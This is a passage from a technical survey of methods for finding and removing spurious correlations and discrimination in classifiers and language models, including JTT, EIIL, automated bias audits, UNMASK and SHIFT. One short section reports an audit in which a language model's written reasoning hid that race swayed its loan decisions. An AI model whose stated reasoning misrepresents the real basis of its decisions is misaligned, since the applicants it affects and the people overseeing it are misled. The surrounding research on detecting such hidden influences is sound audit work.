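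Learning from Failure assumes that the unwanted correlation is easier to learn than the intended rule. To support this, Nam and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A network trained to identify the digit scored 50% on test images without the correlation, compared with 96% after training on unbiased images. A network trained to identify the colour scored almost 100% after either kind of training, because it did not use the digit, which was harder to learn.

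These results are reassuring about difficult clues only for networks trained on similar amounts of data. According to the compression theory of simplicity bias, a network with enough data may also learn a complicated proxy. A helper designed to learn only easy patterns would not make the mistakes that reveal the proxy.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL, 2020) first trains a helper model in the ordinary way and keeps it fixed. It then divides the training data into two groups, called environments, so that the relationship between the helper's output and the label differs as much as possible between them. A method such as IRM then trains a model whose features predict the label in the same way in both environments.

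In the example of 1,000 applicants, one environment would contain the 950 people whose district matches their label, and the other would contain the remaining 50. District would always predict the label correctly in the first environment and incorrectly in the second, while work history would have the same relationship to the label in both. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) recommends this approach for fairness problems in which people's demographic groups are unobserved. But in a test with artificial data, the inferred environments were useful only when the helper relied on the spurious feature. If the helper relies on the intended feature, EIIL treats that feature as unstable, which explains why EIIL failed on coloured digits when colour was the stable feature.

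GEORGE, a 2020 method by Sohoni and colleagues, clusters the examples within each label by their similarity in a trained model's internal representation, then treats the clusters as groups. It assumes that the hidden groups form separate clusters in that representation. A cluster does not have to contain mistakes, and it may reflect any conspicuous difference between examples, including one unrelated to discrimination.

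### When the inferred groups are adequate

In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) give two conditions that inferred groups must meet for methods such as EIIL to remove spurious features. They prove both for data in which the label influences the spurious features and, among examples with the same label, those features are independent of the intended ones.

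Their "falsity exposure" condition requires every spurious feature that helps predict the label to relate to the label differently across groups. Groups based on a helper model's mistakes can easily violate this condition when the data contain more than one unwanted pattern.

Suppose the district matches the label for 90% of applicants and the word "executed" matches it for 75%, independently among people with the same label. A helper that uses both will follow the district whenever they disagree, because the district is more reliable. It therefore misclassifies only people whose district contradicts their label. EIIL separates these people from the rest, but the word is right for 75% of people in both groups. The word therefore looks as stable as an intended feature, and the final model keeps using it. JTT fails in the same way, because copying the misclassified examples makes the district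 less predictive but leaves the word's accuracy at 75%.

The "label balance" condition requires the labels to occur in the same proportions in every group. On MultiNLI, EIIL's two groups had 2.87 and 0.17 examples of one label for every example of another. In an invented hiring case with the same ratios, suitable applicants are four times as likely as unsuitable ones to pass a skills test. Someone who passes has a 92% chance of being suitable in the group with 2.87 suitable applicants for every unsuitable one, but only a 40% chance in the group with 0.17. The test measures ability equally well in both groups, but an invariance method would penalise the model for using it.

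Chen and colleagues propose a method that meets both conditions. It forms groups in which the helper's prediction carries no information about the label, then reweights the examples to balance the labels. They prove that the method removes spurious features if the helper's predictions fully capture those features. The method therefore still needs outside knowledge, as Lin and colleagues' theorem requires, because it depends on a suitable helper.

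### The group labels hidden in model selection

JTT needs no group labels to train a model, but designers must decide how long to train the helper, how large to make λ, and several other settings. Researchers usually try many combinations and compare the resulting models on validation data, which they hold back from training for this purpose. Liu and colleagues chose the combination with the best worst-group accuracy, which they could calculate only because the validation data had group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the benefit disappeared:

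| Worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by worst group | Settings chosen by average |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| JTT, CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure, Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| Learning from Failure, CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Average accuracy is a poor guide because validation data normally contain the same correlation as training data. In the example of 1,000 applicants, a model that relies on district would classify 95% of similar applicants correctly. A model that judged everyone by work history with 90% accuracy would score lower, even though the district model is wrong about every suitable southerner.

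*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) measures this loss as the "price of unawareness". This is the best worst-group accuracy that any combination of settings achieves, divided by the worst-group accuracy of the combination with the highest average accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that choosing settings without group labels does not reduce worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the ratio was 1.36 for JTT and 1.32 for Learning from Failure. On a task of telling even digits from odd ones when the digits' colours were misleading, it was 5.26 for Learning from Failure.

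Designers can tune JTT well with few group labels. It still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues used only 119 validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But someone has to know that the background matters before labelling even those images, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners must be aware of the spurious correlations and define groups accordingly.

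### Twenty algorithms at three levels of knowledge

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tested how much it matters whether researchers know the groups. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. They compared cases where researchers know the groups in both the training and validation data, only in the validation data, or in neither. In the last case, they selected models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the label a model predicts worst. When no groups were available, algorithms that need them used the labels as groups.

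Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, reproduce some of the results for all three cases. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell as the researchers knew less:

| Algorithm | Groups known in training and validation | Known in validation only | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Group DRO | 89.0% | 78.5% | 68.3% |
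| Last-layer retraining | 90.4% | 86.3% | 73.7% |

With no group labels, JTT reached 48.3% on CelebA and Learning from Failure 53.0%, both worse than ordinary training. On average over the 12 data sets, JTT scored 60.1%, almost the same as ordinary training's 59.9%, and Learning from Failure scored 52.9%. Last-layer retraining did best, with 66.2%, and a similar method that retrains the final layer on equal numbers of examples with each label scored 66.1%. Balancing the labels, which designers always have, was therefore more useful than inferring groups from mistakes.

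Yang and colleagues were more optimistic about choosing models without group labels. On six data sets, they compared several selection rules with an ideal rule that always picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy. Models chosen by worst-class accuracy fell short of the ideal rule's worst-group accuracy by 1.8 percentage points on average, compared with 15.0 points for models chosen by average accuracy.

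This works when the worst-off group has a label that the model predicts badly. In CelebA, ordinary training does worst on blond men, and blond hair is the rarer label. In the example of 1,000 applicants, however, the district model correctly classifies 95% of suitable applicants and 95% of unsuitable ones. The fairer model correctly classifies 90% of each, so it would also score lower on worst-class accuracy.

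The algorithms improved results when the data contained a spurious correlation or too few examples of one label. They made little difference when a group was rare but had no special link to the label, and they did not help with groups missing from the training data. A dialect that few people in the training data speak could present either of those last two problems. High worst-group accuracy also does not guarantee a good model, because it often came with lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. In a medical test, lower precision could mean many false alarms.

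### Methods that use no group labels for selection

Later methods try to avoid group labels in validation as well as training. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a technique called logit adjustment, in which the helper's prediction gives the final model a head start during training:

adjusted score for label y = final model's score for y + η × ln P(y | helper's prediction)

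The probability comes from the training data, and η controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose employers hired 95% of the applicants for whom the helper predicts "hire". With η = 1, the final model starts with an advantage of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for "hire", which by itself gives "hire" a probability of 95%. The final model then has to learn only what the helper's prediction does not explain. The researchers remove the adjustment after training, so the final decision depends on what the final model learned.

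They build the helper by training a network on unlabelled images and then fitting a simple classifier on top of it. They also use the helper to choose settings, by dividing the validation data into groups according to the true label and the helper's prediction. On Waterbirds and CelebA, they select the model that does best on its worst group.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose TAB, a method with no settings of its own to choose. It records each training example's loss throughout the helper's training, because counterexamples tend to keep high losses for longer. It then sorts the loss histories within each label into two clusters, copies examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains the final model on the resulting data.

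Asaad and colleagues' method, GERNE, divides the examples of each label according to the helper's confidence. It then draws one batch of examples with the usual mix and another with a larger share of low-confidence examples, and calculates how each batch would change the model. Instead of simply following the more balanced batch, it goes further in the same direction:

update = balanced + β × (balanced − usual)

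If counterexamples make up 5% of the usual batch and 27.5% of the balanced one, β = 1 has the same average effect as a batch with 50% counterexamples.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, with the figure for ordinary training from the same study in brackets:

| Method | How researchers choose its settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit adjustment | Worst combination of label and helper's prediction | 86.1% (72.6%) | 86.5% (47.2%) |
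| TAB | No settings of its own | 55.9% (44.9%) | 40.0% (34.8%) |
| GERNE | Worst-class accuracy | 89.9% (69.1%) | 74.2% (57.6%) |

The rows are not comparable with one another. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller network and only 15% of the CelebA training data. But within their study, TAB reached 40.0% on CelebA, far below group DRO's 85.7%.

The Waterbirds figures for logit adjustment and GERNE probably overstate what designers could achieve without knowing the groups. The standard validation set shows each type of bird equally often against land and water backgrounds, because its creators knew that the background was a problem. Asaad and colleagues say this balance is why GERNE's score barely fell on Waterbirds without group labels, while on CelebA it fell from 86.3% to 74.2%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoided this advantage by weighting the validation images to match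 the training data.

GERNE also did poorly on CivilComments, the data set closest to a real case of discrimination. It scored 63.1% without group labels, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training, and 71.0% with group labels for validation.

Reweighting cannot help if the data contain no counterexamples. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested a related case with photographs of coloured objects. During training, each shape appeared in only three of six colours. On a test with every combination, models identified 47.7% of shapes after ordinary training, 48.9% after JTT and 46.0% after group DRO. With logit adjustment they identified 80.5%, but the researchers attribute this gain to earlier training on unlabelled images, not to the adjustment.

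### Unwanted patterns that stay predictive

A helper model's mistakes show where a pattern fails to predict the label, but not whether using the pattern is acceptable. A proxy for a protected attribute causes no more mistakes than a legitimate feature with the same accuracy, so designers cannot tell from the mistakes which of the two to remove.

Suppose a lender wants a model to judge 800 borrowers by income and not by district. Income correctly predicts whether 85% of them repay, and district does so for 75%. The helper follows income, the better predictor, and is wrong about 120 people. JTT then copies these people until they count as much as the other 680:

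| Features that predict correctly | Borrowers | Weight after copying |
|---|---|---|
| Income and district | 510 | 510 |
| Income only | 170 | 170 |
| District only | 90 | 510 |
| Neither | 30 | 170 |

Income now gives the correct prediction for only half of the weighted data, while district still does for 75%. The final model would stop using income and judge borrowers by where they live. The same procedure would have correctly removed district if district had been the better predictor. These proportions are the same as in Lin and colleagues' example, where the labels could not determine which feature to use.

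### When a fair decision counts as a mistake

Like Hashimoto and colleagues' method, these methods cannot distinguish a wrong label from a real counterexample. Nam and colleagues note that networks tend to learn the counterexamples their method is meant to find late in training, but that they tend to learn randomly mislabelled examples late too.

Systematic label bias can be worse. In the earlier example of biased managers, 90 of the 100 people in group B who passed the test were good workers, but the managers recorded only 45 as good.

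If the helper follows the intended rule and accepts everyone who passed, it contradicts the records for 55 of these 100 people. In 45 of those 55 cases, the record is wrong. With λ = 5, the final model trains on 275 examples of people in group B who passed and were recorded as bad, and 45 who were recorded as good. The share recorded as good falls from 45% to 14%, compared with a fall from 90% to 64% among people in group A who passed. Training therefore strongly pushes the final model to accept people from group A who passed and reject those from group B.

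If the helper instead discriminates by rejecting everyone in group B, its mistakes are the people whom the managers recorded as good. Copying them raises the share recorded as good among those who passed from 45% to 80%, and the final model learns to accept them. So the same method can correct or cause discrimination, depending on what the helper learned before it stopped. Designers could not tell which had happened from the size of the error set, because the two helpers contradict a similar number of recorded labels.

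## Finding unlisted correlations by testing decisions

Under Premise 5 of the case against supervision, designers often do not know the unwanted rule. They can try to find it before training the model further by changing one thing at a time in the model's inputs and seeing which changes affect its decisions. If a program proposes the changes, designers only have to recognise an unacceptable pattern, rather than think of it themselves.

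This search is still needed for the many language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because reading that text, known as a chain of thought, can fail to reveal discrimination. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, judged two versions of a loan application from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model treated the income as implausible and possibly fraudulent in its reasoning, and rejected him. When the application described him as African American, the model treated the same income as a strength and approved the loan. It did not give race as a reason in either explanation.

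### How the search works

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such hidden influences. Their method needs only the model's answers, not its parameters or its training data:

1. Sort the applications into ten clusters with similar content and take three from each.
2. Show these 30 applications to a language model and ask it for concepts that might sway a biased person, such as sex, religion or tone of writing.
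3. Have another language model rewrite each application in two versions, one that strengthens the concept and one that removes or reverses it.
4. Have a third language model judge whether the two versions differ only in that concept. Drop the concept if more than a quarter of the pairs it checks fail.
5. Give both versions to the model under test and compare its decisions.
6. Drop the concept if the model regularly cites it as a reason, which here means in more than 30% of the relevant answers.

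The language model in step 2 sees the applications but not the decisions, so it proposes what could plausibly matter, not what did.

Step 5 uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the decision changed. Suppose an employer tests the concept "speaks Spanish" on 1,000 resumes, with these invented results:

| | Accepted without Spanish | Rejected without Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted with Spanish | 250 | 65 |
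| Rejected with Spanish | 35 | 650 |

The model accepts 31.5% of the resumes with Spanish and 28.5% of those without, an effect of 3 percentage points. If Spanish made no difference, the 100 changed decisions would be equally likely to go either way, like coin tosses. McNemar's statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

(65 − 35)² / (65 + 35) = 9

Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.3% of the time. That would be convincing for a single test, but the search runs many tests. With 100 concepts that have no effect and the usual threshold of 5%, about five would appear to matter by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of concepts. For 100 concepts the threshold is 0.05%, so the Spanish result fails. With 2,000 resumes and the same proportions, the statistic would be 18. Chance would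 produce a value that large about 0.002% of the time, so the result would pass.

To save money, the researchers first test each concept on about 200 applications, then double the number at each stage. They stop early if the evidence is overwhelming or if the concept has almost no chance of reaching the threshold. This cuts the number of queries by about a third.

### Which applicants the models favoured

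The researchers tested seven language models, all released in 2025, on 1,336 resumes, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. They found 52 effects that the models did not regularly cite. Some of these overlap. For example, the search might test sex once by changing a first name and again by changing a pronoun.

| Task | Applicants favoured | Models with the effect | Size in percentage points |
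|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Applicants with names or affiliations that suggest they are Black | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Racial or ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Members of minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People who write flawless English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | People who write formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
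| University | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| University | Racial or ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The search found the effects of race and sex in hiring that Karvonen and Marks had already found by hand on the same resumes. The effects of Spanish, flawless English and formal writing were new. The religious effect in Claude Sonnet 4 was a difference of 3.7 percentage points, or roughly 90 extra approvals for members of minority religions over 2,500 loan applications.

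An employer might not detect effects of this size with its usual statistics. If a model accepted 30% of women and 25% of men with equivalent resumes, the lower rate would be 83% of the higher one, which satisfies the 80% rule of thumb.

Every effect of sex favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers who trained their models not to disadvantage minorities may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice in the other direction when the only sign of race was a person's dialect. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their findings do not contradict each other, but an employer who tested only names could miss prejudice against a dialect. Both Gemma models, made by Google, favoured minorities in university admissions and favoured formal,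 flawless English in loan applications. The second preference could harm people who write in a dialect or a second language.

The Spanish effect appeared in only one model, QwQ-32B, for a software job that did not mention languages. The researchers tested four other models with Spanish, French, German and Mandarin to see whether the effect reflected a preference for language skills or for an ethnic group. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in all four models. French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2.0 points, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This suggests that ethnicity plays a part, but each test used only 200 pairs, and none of the effects passed the corrected threshold.

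### Reasons that a model states openly

Step 6 removes concepts that the model cites as reasons for its decisions, whether or not they are harmless. For example, in a separate test, proficiency in English changed hiring decisions by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table. The search would drop this effect because the model cited English proficiency in 79% of the relevant answers.

Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, discussed applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models. It inferred race from names and counted diversity in an applicant's favour, although the university's instructions never mentioned diversity. The table therefore includes no university effects for Grok. An employer or university that wants to prevent discrimination should also look at the concepts dropped in step 6, because a model can discriminate openly.

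The filter also makes mistakes. In loan decisions, Grok's answers sometimes described an applicant's background as irrelevant, and the program that checks for cited reasons could count this as a citation. Two of the researchers labelled 100 answers, and the program agreed with their labels 84% of the time.

### Searching a classifier's training data

Designers who have the training data can look for suspicious patterns in it before they test the model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) do this for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false. One pattern is that a sentence contains "never", "no" or a similar word. Because the patterns are code, a computer can check every example for them without relying on a language model's judgement.

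The method then narrows down the list in three steps. First, it keeps patterns that predict a label in both one part of the data and a held-out part. Next, it tests whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often on examples where the pattern points to the wrong label. Finally, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

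On MNLI, the sentence data where "never" is a misleading sign of contradiction, the method reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a related model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label had no significant effect on either classifier. This might show that models do not always learn the correlations in their data, but the test had only 27 usable pairs and could easily have missed an effect.

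The results on CivilComments, where mentions of certain groups correlate with toxicity, are closer to a case of discrimination. Six of the ten patterns contained words for racial, religious or other groups. Together they covered all but two ("male" and "female") of the eight identities that people had labelled in the data. The method did not use those labels. A simpler search for the single words most associated with toxicity returned only insults and none of the identities.

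### What an automated search can miss

A search can find only the patterns that the language model proposes. Arcuschin and colleagues ask for broad concepts that apply to many applications, so their search would probably not propose the verb "executed", one of the words that Amazon's recruiting models favoured. Ravuru and Srivastava's method can test a single verb, but not a writing style that nobody can express as a simple rule. Results can also vary between runs. When Arcuschin and colleagues ran their search five times on one model's loan decisions, it found an effect of sex every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

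In another check, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or reject applicants based on a chosen concept. The search detected 34 of 40 such biases. However, they had taken the concepts from the search's earlier proposals, so the result does not show how often the search would miss a concept it had never proposed.

McNemar's test can miss even a concept on the list if the concept's effects cancel out. Kearns and colleagues' model accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. Suppose an auditor writes a black and a white version of 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women. The model accepts only the black version of each man's application and only the white version of each woman's, so 500 decisions change in each direction. McNemar's statistic is zero, although race affects every decision. To detect the effect, the auditor would have to test men and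 women separately or count the changed decisions.

Edits can also change more than the intended concept. The check in step 4 removed 42% of the concepts, including one for age in the hiring task. To make an applicant seem older, the program added jobs from twenty years earlier, which also gave the applicant more experience. An employer could therefore run the whole search and learn nothing about age discrimination. Concepts that pass the check can have the same problem. For example, one edit that added Spanish to a resume also added experience in bilingual education. Ravuru and Srivastava often remove several patterns from a text at once, so they may overstate the effect of each one.

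Detecting small effects takes many applications. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate the smallest effect a test can detect with 80% probability if 20% of decisions change and the corrected significance threshold is 0.1%. It is about 13 percentage points with 200 pairs and 4.6 points with 1,600. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many pairs, so a 1-point effect would need about 34,000. A small employer may not have enough resumes to find the effects in the table.

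### Deciding which effects are wrong

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic change in decisions that a feature causes, whether or not the change is unfair. They describe their results as candidates for further review, not as findings of discrimination. A preference for Spanish speakers could be reasonable for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, but a lender would find it much harder to justify preferring members of a minority religion.

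In Ravuru and Srivastava's results on toxic comments, the presence of words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern. Their method classifies this pattern as a spurious shortcut, but most people would regard an insult as good evidence that a comment is toxic. The statistics and edits established that the classifiers used these words, but did not establish whether they should use them.

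Reviewers may also need to know facts that the search does not supply. In the earlier hiring example, changing an applicant's address from the north of the city to the south would change the decision, so the search could show that the model uses district. Reviewers who did not know that most of group B lived in the south might think this was a harmless preference for shorter commutes.

### Training the effects away and testing again

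Once people have rejected a pattern, designers can train against it with counterfactual pairs or the other methods for named patterns. Arcuschin and colleagues did not do this for the effects they found in hiring, loans and admissions.

Ravuru and Srivastava used their patterns as group labels and retrained the last layer of their classifiers on balanced groups, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with human-labelled groups. On CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with human labels. Ravuru and Srivastava also repeated their editing tests on retrained versions of BERT. After last-layer retraining, removing the patterns changed the predictions by about 60% less than before.

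They balanced the data for every pattern that passed their tests, including insults. This probably taught the classifier to pay less attention to insults as well as to group names, which a human reviewer could have prevented.

Results also depended on the method used to train against the discovered patterns. On MNLI, last-layer retraining reduced BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, while another method raised it to 73.9%. On CivilComments, a third method misclassified fewer harmless comments about each of the eight identities when it used the discovered patterns instead of single words, but it also missed more toxic comments about each identity.

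In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced a chatbot's odd behaviour to particular training examples and then retrained it. Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it on many separate data sets, such as one for writing code and another for refusing harmful requests, and each set can contain accidental patterns. The researchers' search tool starts from a description of a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. It generates prompts with random combinations of features, scores the chatbot's answers, and reuses the features of the prompts that produced the worst failures. Unlike the search for hidden influences on hiring, it can therefore use the model's answers to choose what to test next, but someone has to describe the kind of failure first.

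A second tool looks for the cause of a faulty behaviour by finding the training responses that most resemble it and counting which features their prompts share. For example, the chatbot Tülu 3 sometimes wrote code when a user asked an ordinary question in formal language. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses came from one set of coding exercises.

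Tülu 3 also denied true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it. The training data contained about 250 questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the correct response to each denied the premise. The chatbot had learned to deny any claim in that form. Murray and colleagues trained new versions with fewer of these questions, or with added questions about true inventions and correct answers. Both changes reduced the false denials, and the chatbots still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

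The added questions are disambiguating data. The researchers could choose them because they had discovered the unwanted rule, as premise 4 requires. However, the experiment did not concern discrimination and left out the reinforcement learning that normally follows this stage of training. Tracing a behaviour to its source also requires access to the training data, which an employer who buys a commercial model will rarely have.

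Neither retraining study involved a model that judges job or loan applicants. Ravuru and Srivastava tested their editing only on patterns they had already found. Training against one clue can make another do more harm, as with Li and colleagues' images of cars, so designers who retrain a model would need to repeat the whole search on the new version.

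## Finding and removing correlations inside the model

Searching for correlations by editing resumes can test only the patterns that a person or a language model has proposed. Designers who can inspect a model's internal calculations can instead list what the model responds to, then ask which items should affect its decisions. If they find one that shouldn't, they can remove it from the calculation without collecting new labels.

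### Splitting a model's activity into features

A language model represents each piece of its input as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates layer by layer. A single number in the list, or neuron, rarely has a clear meaning, because it usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features that people can interpret more easily. For a list of activations x, it finds

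x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each f is that feature's strength for the current input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training penalises large values of f, so only a few features are active at a time. One feature might respond to "she" and "her", and another to words about hospitals.

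To find out what a feature does, researchers can ablate it, which means that they set its strength to zero and see how the model's output changes. Ablating many thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so they estimate the effects from gradients:

effect of removal on the loss ≈ −(strength of the feature) × (change in the loss per unit of strength)

If a feature has a strength of 3, and each extra unit of strength lowers the loss by 0.2, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. The model therefore relies on the feature to predict the label.

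### SHIFT and the biographies

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, combine these tools in a method called SHIFT:

1. Train a classifier on top of a language model in the ordinary way.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's predictions, and list the features with the largest effects.
3. Have a person judge whether each listed feature is relevant to the task.
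4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

They tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that records each person's profession and gender. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but its training data contained only male professors and female nurses. The data were ambiguous because a classifier could label every biography correctly using either gender or profession.

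The classifier used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Step 2 produced a list of 67 features. For each feature, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and looked at the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed the feature. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

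| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

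Gender accuracy is how often the prediction matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%. The first two columns together imply that the original classifier was right about 99% of the male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT these figures were about 93% and 85%, and after further training they were 95% and 91%.

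The researchers' judgements worked at least as well as gender labels for choosing which features to remove. They could not apply the same method to neurons, because they found almost none they could interpret.

According to premise 3 of the case against supervision, designers need disambiguating data to exclude an unwanted rule. SHIFT is a counterexample, because it excluded the gender rule even though no training label contradicted that rule in any step, including the last. The argument's conclusion still holds, because it concerns labelled examples alone and SHIFT adds a person's judgement about features.

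### What the reviewer has to recognise

Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT removes unintended signals even when designers do not know in advance what those signals are. This is partly right, because the reviewer has to decide only whether a feature is relevant to the task, which can be easier than deciding whether it discriminates. In the hiring example, a reviewer who saw a feature that responds to street names in the south of the city could reject it without knowing that most of group B lives there, because an address does not indicate ability.

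But the reviewer still has to recognise which features are irrelevant. A feature that responds to "executed" and "captured" might look like evidence of achievement, and a reviewer who had never heard of Amazon's recruiting tool would probably keep it. The test with biographies avoided this difficulty because gender is one of the most familiar biases in machine learning and the researchers had built the training data around it, so they knew what they were likely to find.

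The bias was also unusually easy to remove. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a much simpler method, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training. A classifier trained on the edited text, using an early layer of the same kind of model, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in its worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training. With the layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was 86.5%. SHIFT reached only 58.5% worst-group accuracy when the features closest to the input words were left in place. Much of its success therefore came from removing features tied to individual gendered words that designers could have listed themselves.

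The list of features may also be incomplete. The autoencoders failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and a reviewer cannot interpret this remainder. If it contained an unwanted correlation, the reviewer might see that something in it affected the decision but not what that was.

### Larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, report results on the same biographies for two larger models from Google, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They also propose a faster way to find the features, called CircuitLasso. Instead of estimating the effect of removing each feature, it records the strengths z of all the features at one layer and fits a simple model that predicts the label from them:

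minimise over w: prediction loss + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|)

The researchers choose the size λ of the penalty, which sets most of the weights w to exactly zero. The features with the largest remaining weights form the list. The researchers then manually pick out the features related to gender and set them to zero.

| Worst-group accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
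| Before editing | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with further training | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with further training | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |

Removing features was much less effective in the larger models unless the researchers also retrained the classifier. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT alone reduced gender accuracy from 79.5% to 51.6%, so the classifier's predictions no longer tracked gender, but profession accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.8%. Gender had been enough to fit the original labels, so there had been little pressure on the classifier to learn about professions. Training it further without the gender features, on the same male professors and female nurses, raised profession accuracy to 94.2%.

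CircuitLasso was as accurate as SHIFT and seven to eight times faster. On the largest model, finding and removing the features took 107 seconds with CircuitLasso and 908 with SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time people spent interpreting features, which probably took longer. Yin and colleagues claim only that CircuitLasso is faster and treat the small differences in accuracy as incidental.

The penalty could cause a problem when two features carry the same information. If they always occur together, giving all the weight to one fits the labels as well as splitting it between them, and the other may never appear on the reviewer's list. During further training, the model could then come to rely on the feature the reviewer did not see. This did not noticeably happen with the biographies, where gender accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% after further training. It might happen in hiring, where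 many features can stand in for the same protected attribute.

Concept bottleneck probing, in the last row, gives the classifier only scores for how closely each text matches various concepts. It did worse than SHIFT on the smallest model but matched it on the largest, so the tests on larger models don't show that sparse autoencoders are necessary for this task.

### Replacing the reviewer with a language model

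In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated the reviewer's part of SHIFT. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five passages that activated each feature most and the five words the feature promoted most. Claude then scored from 0 to 4 how closely the feature related to concepts such as gender and profession.

Claude's scores agreed only moderately with the researchers' own. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.44 means they agree 72% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues had adjusted Claude's instructions after comparing its scores with their own labels on 60 examples. Claude tended to miss real connections, so they counted any score above 0 as a connection.

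Their aim was to compare autoencoders, not to build fair classifiers. They score an autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

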